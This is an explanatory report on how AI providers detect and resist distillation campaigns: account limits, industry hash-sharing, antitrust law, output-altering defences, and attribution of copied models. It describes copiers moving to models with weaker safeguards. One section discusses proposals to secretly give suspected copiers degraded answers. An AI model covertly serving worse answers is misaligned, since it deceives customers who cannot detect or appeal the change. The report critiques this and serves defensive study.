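Broad terms also hinder honest customers. A ban on using outputs to develop a competing model may leave a university unsure whether it can publish a dataset of a model's answers, or a small company unsure whether it can fine-tune a model for its own customer service. Careful customers will give up such projects, even though the ban doesn't stop someone intent on copying the model.

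### Blocking dangerous subjects

Some subjects are dangerous enough that providers already restrict them for everyone. These restrictions can also hinder copying. Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable because of them. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

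Fable's safeguards worked, but they mostly shifted the campaign to two other models rather than ending it. One of those was an older Anthropic model. If a provider protects only its newest model, copiers can still use a slightly worse teacher from the same provider. Even a provider that protects all its models depends on its competitors to do the same.

Restrictions do the most harm to customers who defend computer systems, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers. Providers usually address this with a trusted-access programme, which opens a restricted subject to people who have shown who they are and why they need it. Anthropic concludes that in biology such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities, because classifiers cannot reliably identify the purpose of highly technical work.

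Blocking a subject stops a copier from collecting worked examples in it, but the copier can still copy the model's general reasoning, which Anthropic found also makes a student model better in that subject.

### Who can see a campaign

These measures all require someone to see enough of a campaign to act on it. CNAS traces requests through several kinds of company, each of which sees a different part of the campaign.

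| Route | What the company on that route can see | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Prompt, account, network address, behaviour over time | All of it |
| Cloud host | The same, for the models it serves | Little or nothing |
| Commercial routing service | Its own customer's account and requests | The prompt, under the service's credentials and address |
| Routing software run by the customer | No outside company is involved | The prompt, under whatever credentials the customer uses |
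| Unauthorised reseller | Often everything, sometimes very little | The prompt, under a false or borrowed identity |

The last three rows describe requests that reach the developer's own API. If the requests go to a cloud host instead, the host sees what the developer would have seen.

Whoever runs the model can compare requests from thousands of accounts that look unrelated, because every request must include the prompt. An intermediary can replace the name, payment card and network address without affecting the answer. It can also encrypt the prompt in transit, but the computer that runs the model must decrypt it to produce a reply. A copier can reword a request but still has to ask for the work it wants done. However, as the previous section showed, content alone often cannot separate copiers from honest customers.

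A commercial routing service knows which customer sent each request, but the model's host does not. The service may also split one customer's requests among several hosts, so that no host sees the whole pattern. CNAS notes that these services earn money by processing as many requests as possible and have no obligation to share what they know. Developers have some leverage because the services depend on continued access to the models. When customers run the routing software themselves, there is no third party that developers could ask for this information.

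Dividing a campaign also makes it harder to detect statistically. In the previous section's example, a copier's batch of 1,500 requests differed from ordinary traffic by more than eight standard deviations. If the copier divides those requests equally among ten companies, each company sees 150, and the difference falls to 2.7 standard deviations. A company that tests thousands of groups will regularly see differences that large by chance.

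The ten companies could recover the lost evidence without showing each other a single prompt. Each would share its score $z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which its part of the traffic differs from normal, and they would calculate

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i.$$

With ten scores of 2.7, the result is again above eight. The calculation assumes that the companies know which ten groups belong to the same campaign, so they first have to share something that connects the groups, such as a network address or a prompt template.

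### Sharing signals between companies

CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can read the text from the hash. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, already lets its members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, so they can recognise a file without sharing the file itself. Two AI companies that found the same hash in their traffic would know they had both received the same prompt.

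This would have worked well against Alibaba's campaign, which added one fixed prompt to every request, because providers could hash only that prompt and ignore the changing questions around it. It would work less well on the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic described in February, which arrived in many variations, because changing even one letter gives an ordinary hash a different value. Fingerprints that are similar for similar texts would catch more variations, but they would also match more innocent prompts and reveal more about what customers had written.

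The Frontier Model Forum is the most likely host for such a database. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement successfully, under arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, based on a Bloomberg report, adds that the three companies now use the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

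The Forum does not cover the whole market. When CNAS published its paper in June, neither xAI nor routing services such as OpenRouter were members. CNAS wants both included. A copier who finds that three companies share information can use a fourth, or split one job between a member and a non-member, much as Zhipu split its security project between two companies' models.

Shared lists also spread mistakes. In the example with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 69% of the flagged accounts belonged to honest users. If five companies each banned every account that any of them had flagged, one error could cut a customer off from most of the leading models. A company that receives a shared signal should therefore check its own evidence before it acts.

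### Antitrust and privacy law

American antitrust law makes competitors cautious about exchanging information, which they could use to fix prices or exclude a rival. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that, as of April, uncertainty about what the law permits was limiting what members of the Forum shared about distillation. Its author thinks courts would probably allow narrow exchanges of security information. But each exchange would need its own analysis, and company lawyers tend to be careful.

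Cyber-threat sharing offers a precedent for resolving this. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, since the information is technical and has nothing to do with prices. Congress then included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Distillation doesn't fit this precedent neatly, because a copier misuses a commercial service and needs no malware or break-in. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on AI. The 2015 law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

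The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, also complicates sharing between companies because it restricts when a service provider may disclose its customers' messages and records. One exception allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. A company that warns a competitor about a campaign aimed mainly at the competitor's model would seem to have a weaker claim to this exception than one protecting its own.

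CNAS recommends official guidance that would allow companies to share account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts, but not personal details of legitimate users. Such guidance can clarify a legal exception but cannot widen it, so if a court later decided that a hashed prompt counts as the content of a message, the companies would need Congress to change the law.

### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

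On 23 April 2026, the White House science office promised in a memorandum (NSTM-4) that the government would tell AI companies which foreign actors were copying their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The government may have information the companies lack. For example, CNAS suggests that the NSA could work out who is behind an anonymous set of accounts or how several proxy networks are connected.

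The memorandum cannot change antitrust or privacy law, and it imposes no penalties. A commentary in Lawfare called it "governmental fist-shaking" that was unlikely to worry Chinese developers. The joint advisory in September delivered some of the promised information. In it, NSA, CISA and the FBI urged model providers, cloud platforms and routing services to correlate activity with one another, but this advice does not resolve the companies' legal questions.

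The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would go further. According to Just Security, it would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers and decide whether to restrict exports to them, and it could block their property. The bill would also create a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to report to the government. The version the committee approved contained no antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other, which Just Security recommends adding.

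The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost about $35 million through 2031. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. It had evidently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

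Even if the bill passes, listing a company for export restrictions might not oblige American providers to refuse its requests. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not currently treat API access to a model as a controlled item. A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would change that.

In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reported in October on a newer, more modest proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

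### Competitors and researchers

That definition matters because rules against copying can also protect the largest companies from competition. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, warns that if American developers could offer only models that nobody can distil, two or three leading companies would benefit at the expense of everyone else who builds on their work. He argues that the government should punish industrial-scale fraud but not restrict distillation itself.

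Critics of H.R. 8283 want a similar distinction. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes concern that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect help decide what the government punishes. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

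This seems right for government sanctions. A start-up that uses its real name, pays its bills and trains a small model on some of the answers it receives may be breaking a contract, but it has not run thousands of false accounts. The campaigns described in 2026 would still qualify for sanctions.

The same distinction gives honest competitors less protection against providers. A provider has to set its volume limits and identity checks before it knows who is committing fraud, and its terms can forbid customers from building competing models, even openly. It also decides which researchers get an exemption, although some of them may be studying faults in its models. A provider could reduce that conflict of interest by publishing its criteria for research access and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Researchers would still have to apply, and a small competitor would still need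 permission from the company it hopes to compete with.

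## Changing outputs so that they teach less

Limits on accounts reduce how many replies a copier can collect. A provider can also change the replies so that a student model learns less from each one. However, honest customers receive the same replies, and most of what makes a reply useful to them also makes it useful for training.

### Summarising or removing the reasoning

The APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini return the final answer in full but only a summary of the reasoning trace. Anthropic says that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. The s1 project gives some reason to expect this, since its student model did much worse after training on reasoning that had been cut short.

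A stricter provider could withhold all the working. Jiang tested this in DistillGuard, along with eight other settings of defences that alter a finished reply. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model standing in for a commercial one, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 others). Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on each altered set. Jiang then tested each student on 500 competition maths problems, 164 programming problems and a set of conversations that another model marked out of ten. Jiang also scored the altered answers to estimate what honest customers would lose.

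| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation | Average loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Replies cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the working was the only defence that had a large effect, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that no defence worked for code because a program contains its own reasoning, so a student model can learn the method from the solution. The apparent gains in code mean little, since a model that scores 93.9% solves only four more problems than one that scores 91.5%.

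The maths result is hard to interpret because removing the working also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%. The defence deletes text only after the teacher has finished writing, so a correct final answer should still be correct. A fall that large suggests that the software often deleted or garbled the answer too, or that the scoring program failed to recognise it, although Jiang treats the fall as a consequence of withholding reasoning. If the answers were damaged, the student trained on many examples with nothing useful in them. A version that left the answers intact would then harm honest users less, but might also give less protection against copying.

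### Paraphrasing and planted errors

For paraphrasing, a second model rewrote each of the teacher's answers, with instructions to keep them correct. No strength of paraphrasing hurt the student. Jiang concludes that a rewrite that preserves an answer's correctness and content also preserves what a student can learn from it. The rewritten code scored 9 to 12% lower than the original because the rewriting sometimes renamed variables or broke unusual cases, so the defence would have affected programmers more than the copier.

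Jiang planted errors by having the teacher write plausible wrong solutions to a random share of the prompts. At a share of 30%, the accuracy of the maths answers customers would receive fell by 23.5%, while the student's maths score fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The s1 student also learned well from a set in which nearly half the solutions were wrong. A copier with an answer key can discard wrong solutions, but customers who don't know the answer can't.

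Jiang's copier is as simple as possible. It sends each prompt once and trains on every reply. A defence that fails against this copier should also fail against a more careful one, but success here is much weaker evidence that the defence would work against other copiers. The student and teacher also came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier.

The way Jiang measures protection has a weakness too. It divides the student's score with the defence by its score without, so cutting replies off at 512 tokens gives 64.4/67.8, or 0.95. But the student was already a capable model, and Jiang's main results don't include its score before training. If the teacher's answers taught it little, even a perfect defence would give a ratio close to 1. It is more informative to ask how much of the gain from copying a defence removes:

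$$R = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_0}{S_{\text{undefended}} - S_0}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the student's score without any copied data, and the other two terms are its scores after training on altered and unaltered answers. A defence that has no effect scores 0, one that removes the whole benefit of copying scores 1, and one that leaves the student worse off than with no copied data scores above 1. Jiang reports that the student trained on answers without working did worse in maths than it had before training, so that defence would score above 1.

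### Choosing words that mislead a student

A model often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, favours the continuations that would most harm a student model trained on them.

The provider can't see the copier's student, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in, with weights $\theta$. It also chooses a task to protect, such as maths, and measures the stand-in's errors on that task with a loss $\ell(\theta)$. Suppose someone trained the stand-in to produce token $k$ in the current context. Its weights would move a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and its loss on the task would change by about $\eta\,\Delta(k)$, where

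$$\Delta(k) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(k).$$

A positive $\Delta(k)$ means that learning this token would make the stand-in worse at the task. With $q(k)$ for the teacher's own probability and $T$ for the temperature, the teacher then draws its next token from

$$\tilde{q}(k) \propto q(k)^{1/T} \, e^{\lambda \Delta(k)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and at zero the teacher writes as usual. Working out the gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut:

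$$\Delta(k) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\theta)}(k) - \log p_\theta(k)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The provider copies the stand-in and shifts the copy's weights slightly to make it worse at the task. The provider then favours tokens to which the worse copy assigns a higher probability than the original does. This takes two runs of a small model for each token of the reply.

Two equally good words might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for the second word and 0 for the first, and the temperature is 1, the second word's probability rises from 40% to 64%, with no loss to the reader. But the same push also makes mistakes more likely. If the teacher has a 0.1% chance at each token of making an error that ruins the solution, the push raises it to 0.27%. Over 200 such tokens, the chance of avoiding any such error falls from 82% to 58%.

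Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The scores below are percentages averaged over the three maths tests from their earlier comparison.

| What the student trained on | Score before RL | Score after RL |
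|---|---|---|
| No copied answers | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Altered answers, teacher 10% worse | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Altered answers, teacher 30% worse | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Altered answers, teacher 86% worse | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Right after fine-tuning, the defence's weakest setting had removed 23% of the gain from copying and the middle one 53%. After RL, the students from both settings scored as well as the one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting still hurt the student, and at that setting the teacher was of little use.

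However, the student that copied nothing reached 40.3 after RL, so copying unaltered answers added only 0.3 points. For this student, RL erased most of the benefit of copying as well as the harm from the defence. The clearest evidence against the defence comes from Minerva, one of the two harder tests. After RL, the student scored 36.9 without copied answers, 39.4 with unaltered ones, and 39.3 and 39.2 with the two milder kinds of altered answers. Copying therefore added about 2.5 points on Minerva, and the defence removed almost none of that gain.

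A second experiment had the opposite result. It used Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a 7-billion-weight Qwen teacher. After RL, the student scored 24.3 without copied answers, 27.9 with unaltered ones, and only 22.3 (10% setting) and 21.4 (30% setting) with altered ones. RL did not undo the harm from the altered answers, and the copier would have done better to copy nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this student may simply have had a worse teacher. If so, the provider could have got the same protection by serving a slightly worse model, without choosing tokens specially.

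RL can therefore undo this defence, but it doesn't always. The teacher's loss of accuracy is a stronger objection. In the Llama experiment, settings that took away less than 10% of the teacher's accuracy had no visible effect on the student, even before RL. At that stage, the student scored 18.4 and 18.7 with altered answers and 18.5 with unaltered ones. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept, since its customers could move to a competitor whose model is better and less protected.

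In the same study, summarizing the reasoning gave similarly little protection once RL followed. Summaries still have other uses, such as keeping passwords and keys in the hidden reasoning from reaching the reader.

In 2025, Pingzhi Li and colleagues proposed DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer instead of changing how it samples. The retraining aims to keep the teacher's answers useful to readers but make them mislead a student model. The researchers reported that students' performance fell severely while the teacher's fell little or not at all. That would be a much better trade-off than antidistillation sampling offers, but they too tested only students that had not been trained with RL.

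### Giving many accounts the same random numbers

A different defence keeps each customer's answers as good as before but makes them less varied across accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the random numbers that software uses to draw each token. The same prompt and the same random numbers produce the same reply.

Normally each request gets fresh random numbers. In the new method, the provider sorts each request into a topic by its meaning, then counts how many requests the account has already made on that topic. The topic and the count determine the seed, a number from which the software generates all the random numbers for the reply. All accounts' first questions about quadratic equations therefore get the same random numbers, and their second questions share a different set.

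A person with one account never gets the same seed twice. Each reply comes from the model's normal distribution and doesn't depend on the person's earlier replies, so no single account shows any difference from ordinary sampling. But a copier who asks the same question through fifty new accounts gets the same answer from all of them.

The theory gives an upper limit on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and its performance on new data. Suppose $K$ accounts send $T$ requests each. With ordinary sampling, the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the simplest version of the method, which has no topics, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so adding accounts doesn't reduce it. With 50 accounts, this limit is about seven times larger than with ordinary sampling. With $N$ topics, the main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, so the theorem guarantees protection only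 against campaigns that use more accounts than topics. Zhipu used 273 accounts in June, for example, so the guarantee would have applied only if it had kept to fewer than 273 topics.

Diao and colleagues first tested the method on image generators. They trained a small student on a million images that a larger model had made for 50 simulated accounts. They then measured the student's Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The distance was 8.5 with ordinary sampling and 29.8 when the accounts shared all their random numbers and the software sorted every request correctly. It was 21.1 when sharing and sorting accuracy were both 90%, and only 9.2 when both were 70%. The protection therefore depends heavily on how accurately the provider sorts requests.

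For the language tests, a large Qwen model answered maths and programming problems, each in ten wordings. Requests on the same topic shared a seed 70% of the time. The last column shows the share of the copying gain that the defence removed.

| Test | Student | No copied answers | Ordinary answers | Answers with shared seeds | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
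| GSM8K (maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

These are real losses, but the students still kept more than half of their gains. The programming result is the least certain because the difference is only 11 of 164 problems. The researchers scored the students right after fine-tuning, so later RL might close part of the gap.

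The experiment's set-up favoured the defence. The provider used 7,500 topics for each maths collection and 20,000 for code, or roughly one per original problem, so the results apply to a copier who wants ten solutions to every problem. A collection with one solution per question, such as s1's, would probably lose much less, because sharing random numbers between different questions does not make their answers alike. Diao and colleagues expect weaker protection against broad campaigns, and acknowledge that a copier who adapted could recover some of the lost variety.

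Some honest customers would notice the method. Researchers who put the same questions to a model through many accounts would see less variety than the model would produce without it, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access without shared seeds. The guarantee also applies only to each account separately, so thirty pupils who used their own accounts to ask for an essay on *Macbeth* in the same words could all receive the same essay.

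### Worse answers for suspected copiers

A provider could avoid most of these drawbacks by changing only the replies it sends to copiers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts so that the copier gains less. The suggested changes include reducing reasoning and sending the request to a less capable model, according to CyberInsider. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this without telling the user when they are highly confident that a request is malicious.

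The argument for changing outputs secretly is that a banned copier knows to switch accounts. Copiers have replaced banned accounts within hours, whereas one who doesn't notice that the outputs have changed might train on poor data for weeks. But the agencies themselves say that copiers already run elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Honest customers are much less likely than copiers to notice the change, because they tend to check fewer replies. Suppose the altered replies are right 72% of the time instead of 80%. A copier who checks 10,000 of them against known answers will see a drop of about 20 standard errors, far too large to be chance. A small business that checks 50 will see a drop of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

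The main objection, made by Stan, is that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers "with no way to know". The number of false alarms depends on the detector. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. Requiring high confidence helps, but the provider would need to know its real error rate. Appeals would help reveal that rate, but customers can't appeal if they never learn that their answers were changed.

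Secrecy also makes each mistake more harmful. A customer whose request the provider blocks gets an error message and can complain or use another model, but a law firm with secretly degraded answers keeps paying for the better model, relies on the worse one and may miss a clause in a contract. Benchmark builders, who are among the most likely to trigger a false alarm, would publish scores for a version of the model that other customers don't use. Stan reports that the agencies want providers to inform legitimate researchers, but a provider that degrades a researcher's answers by mistake has failed to recognise the researcher as legitimate, so it wouldn't know to inform them.

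It is also unclear how much switching to a weaker model would protect a provider. When Javaheri and colleagues replaced a 14-billion-weight teacher with a 7-billion-weight one, their 7-billion-weight student's score went from 80.1% to 80.4%. Small students often learn no more from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one. A company whose own model is close to the best would probably lose more from the switch, but the experiment didn't include such a student.

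Customers can at least see bans and identity checks like Anthropic's. If a provider does alter replies in secret, it could do so only for accounts that are also linked to a campaign by payment records or shared infrastructure, and have a person make the decision. It could also record every altered reply, so that it can refund customers it later clears and tell them which work to redo.

### How to test a defence

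A test of a defence has to begin by stating what the copier can do, because the same defence can work against one copier and fail against another. This includes how many accounts and requests the copier has, whether it can check answers, how much computing power it has for RL, and which other teachers it could use instead. For example, shared random numbers do nothing against a copier with a single account, and planted errors work best against one that can't check answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Lena Libon and colleagues, 2026) discusses how such assumptions can change whether a defence counts as effective.

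The tester then needs to train at least three copies of the same student: one on altered answers, one on unaltered answers, and one on no copied answers. Without the third, a small difference between the first two could mean either that the defence failed or that the unaltered answers taught the student little in the first place.

As in a test of how much copying helps, another copy could train on the best open model's answers. Every copy should go through the copier's full training, including RL, more than once, because scores can vary between runs. In the study by Javaheri and colleagues, the undefended Qwen2.5-0.5B student scored 35.8 before RL in the main comparison and 38.0 in the experiment on altered sampling, although the set-up was meant to be the same. That 2.2-point difference is not much smaller than the 3.1 points by which the 10% setting appeared to weaken the student.

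Providers need to measure losses to honest users separately for each kind of work. An average would hide that light paraphrasing barely reduced performance in maths but reduced it by 9% in programming. Accuracy alone also doesn't measure what a researcher loses when answers become less varied, or when a summary leaves out the step they wanted to check.

Finally, someone who knows how the defence works and has a realistic budget should try to beat it. *The Distillation Game* (2026), by Youssef Allouah and colleagues, is about adaptive attacks of this kind, but Javaheri and colleagues list it, along with Libon's paper and DOGe, among the studies that measure student models before any RL. The tests in this section leave different gaps.

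| Test | Student with no copied answers | Loss to honest users | Copier adapts to the defence | RL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | No score in the main results | Measured | No | No |
| Javaheri and colleagues, altered sampling | Measured | Measured | No | Yes |
| Diao and colleagues | Measured | None for a single account, by proof | No | No |

### Grades and tasks

All three studies trained students on a teacher's answers. None tested a defence against a copier who uses the teacher to grade attempts or write RL tasks. Anthropic's September report describes Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude for such work, but reports no test of whether altered outputs would have hindered them. The likely effects of altering outputs in these cases have to be inferred from how the training works.

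A grade may be a single number, so there is no reasoning to summarise and no wording to change. The provider can only change the number. Suppose it secretly reverses a share $e$ of pass-or-fail grades at random. An attempt that deserves the grade $r$, either 0 or 1, then receives on average

$$e + (1 - 2e)\,r.$$

If the fraction of grades reversed, $e$, is below one half, good attempts still score better on average than bad ones, so the student still learns in the right direction. When about half the attempts pass, the copier needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many grades to get an equally clear signal. If one grade in ten is reversed, the copier needs about 56% more requests. An honest examiner whose grades were reversed at the same rate would give one candidate in ten the wrong result.

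A consistent bias in a grader's scores, such as a slight preference for long answers, would harm the copier more than random errors would, because the student model would learn to exploit the bias. But a company that used the same grader to choose between two versions of its chatbot would release the wordier one, and grading more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

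Tasks are also hard to spoil, because the copier already has to test each one on its student model, which removes many of the faulty ones. Wrong answer keys that survive this testing could still do damage, but teachers who ask for exercises would also receive them and pass them on to their pupils. Paraphrasing a problem leaves it just as useful for practice. Test programs and simulated environments are code, which none of Jiang's defences protected.

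Shared random numbers might work better here than they do on answers. Suppose a copier sends the same request for a hard geometry problem ten times a day from each of 100 accounts. Ordinary sampling could return up to 1,000 different problems. With shared random numbers and correct sorting, every account would get the same ten problems, and a teacher with one account would still get ten good ones. The benefit would shrink if each request described a different setting or started from a different bug report, as in DeepSeek's published method for building tasks.

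## Examining a finished model for signs of copying

When a company releases a model, a provider that suspects copying can send the model questions like any other customer. If the weights are public, the provider can also calculate the probability the model assigns to any text. Account records may already show what the company collected. Examining the finished model can add evidence that the company trained on that material, but not that it lacked permission.

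### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A student trained on a teacher's answers should find that teacher's writing unusually predictable. But some models write text that every model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore measured how much more predictable each candidate teacher's writing had become since an earlier version of the student. Each answer by a candidate gets the score

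$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S,$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, first under the earlier version $R$ and then under the student $S$. Suppose teacher A's answers average 0.6 under the earlier version and 0.5 under the student, while teacher B's average 1.3 and 0.9. The student still finds A's writing easier, but B has the higher score, 0.4 against 0.1, and is the likelier teacher.

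The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 4 billion weights, each on about a thousand answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Raw predictability never picked the right teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have trained on its answers, including the second version of s1.

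It is harder to decide whether the teacher is on the list at all. For this, Rawat and colleagues took the margin $\delta$ between the two highest average scores and tested whether it exceeded a threshold $\tau$ by more than chance:

$$t = \frac{\delta - \tau}{s_d / \sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, about 200, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the top two candidates' scores. They named a teacher only if two separate sets of questions both gave a significant result for the same candidate. This identified 13 of the 19 teachers. All six misses were students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write long reasoning and seems to leave a fainter trace.

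The test needs the student's probabilities and a suitable earlier version, so it mostly works on models with public weights. The test also depends on reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, its accuracy on R1's students fell from 100% to zero. A provider has its own model's full traces, but a fair comparison would also need traces from rival closed models, which it doesn't have.

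Rawat and colleagues also examined models whose training is in dispute, and call the results preliminary. DeepSeek-R1 came out close to OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. It also strongly preferred the unusual Unicode characters that o1 tends to use, scoring 0.94 on the researchers' measure of that preference, while four students deliberately trained on o1 scored between 0.06 and 0.07. R1's score is more than ten times as high as those of the known students, which is a reason for caution. The researchers used DeepSeek-MoE-16B as R1's earlier version, but it is a far smaller and very different model, so much of the gap may come from other changes between the two. Some of the resemblance to o1 could also come from OpenAI answers on the web pages that R1's base model trained on.

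### Sentence patterns that survive later training

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a test that needs only text. Their software replaces each word with its part of speech and counts runs of three to five. This captures habits such as Llama 3.3's numbered step headings or the way Qwen3-8B keeps writing "let me". Each candidate's answers give an average profile. The software measures the distance $d_i$ between the student's answer to question $i$ and the profile of teacher $T$, then compares it with the distances of the other candidates:

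$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma_T} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(d_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the other candidates' average distance on that question and $\sigma_T$ is the spread of their distances. The lowest $Z$ marks the likeliest teacher.

Jang and colleagues compared the two methods on 19 small students trained on maths and 19 trained on conversation. To count false accusations, both teams removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test identified another model as the teacher. The last column gives the results when the researchers set the threshold without any students of the true teacher.

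| Test | Method | Teachers found | False accusations | False accusations, unfamiliar teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, maths | Earlier version | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, maths | Earlier version | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, maths | Sentence patterns | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, conversation | Earlier version | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
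| Jang and colleagues, conversation | Sentence patterns | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

Every student model in the table had learned from some teacher, so the figures don't measure how often either method would falsely detect copying in a model that had learned from none.

A commercial student would also go through more training before release. Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models that other groups had built from R1's students, ten of them through reinforcement learning or similar methods without any new R1 text. Checking sentence patterns identified R1 as the source for all twelve, on both maths and conversation. Comparing each model with an earlier version also identified all twelve on maths, but at most four on conversation. When the earlier version had already trained on R1's answers, this method identified only three on maths, because the comparison cancelled out the evidence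 that both versions shared.

The text-only method often can't tell closely related candidate teachers apart, and later fine-tuning on other text can hide an earlier teacher. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a company didn't copy a model.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A provider can also prepare for an examination by marking its model's text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes software that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens more likely. One marked passage in the paper has 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected from a human writer.

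*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. The researchers had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained another Llama model on datasets with different shares of watermarked text. Because the student's ordinary writing hardly showed the watermark, they ran watermarked text from the teacher through the student and checked whether its next-token predictions favoured green tokens, counting each context only once.

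If the student never saw marked text, the number of green predictions follows a binomial distribution. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the student picks green 25.3% of the time. Over 1,000 predictions, that is indistinguishable from chance, but over a million, the excess is almost seven standard deviations. In the experiment, even when marked text made up as little as 5% of the training data, the chance of a result that strong without it was below one in 100,000.

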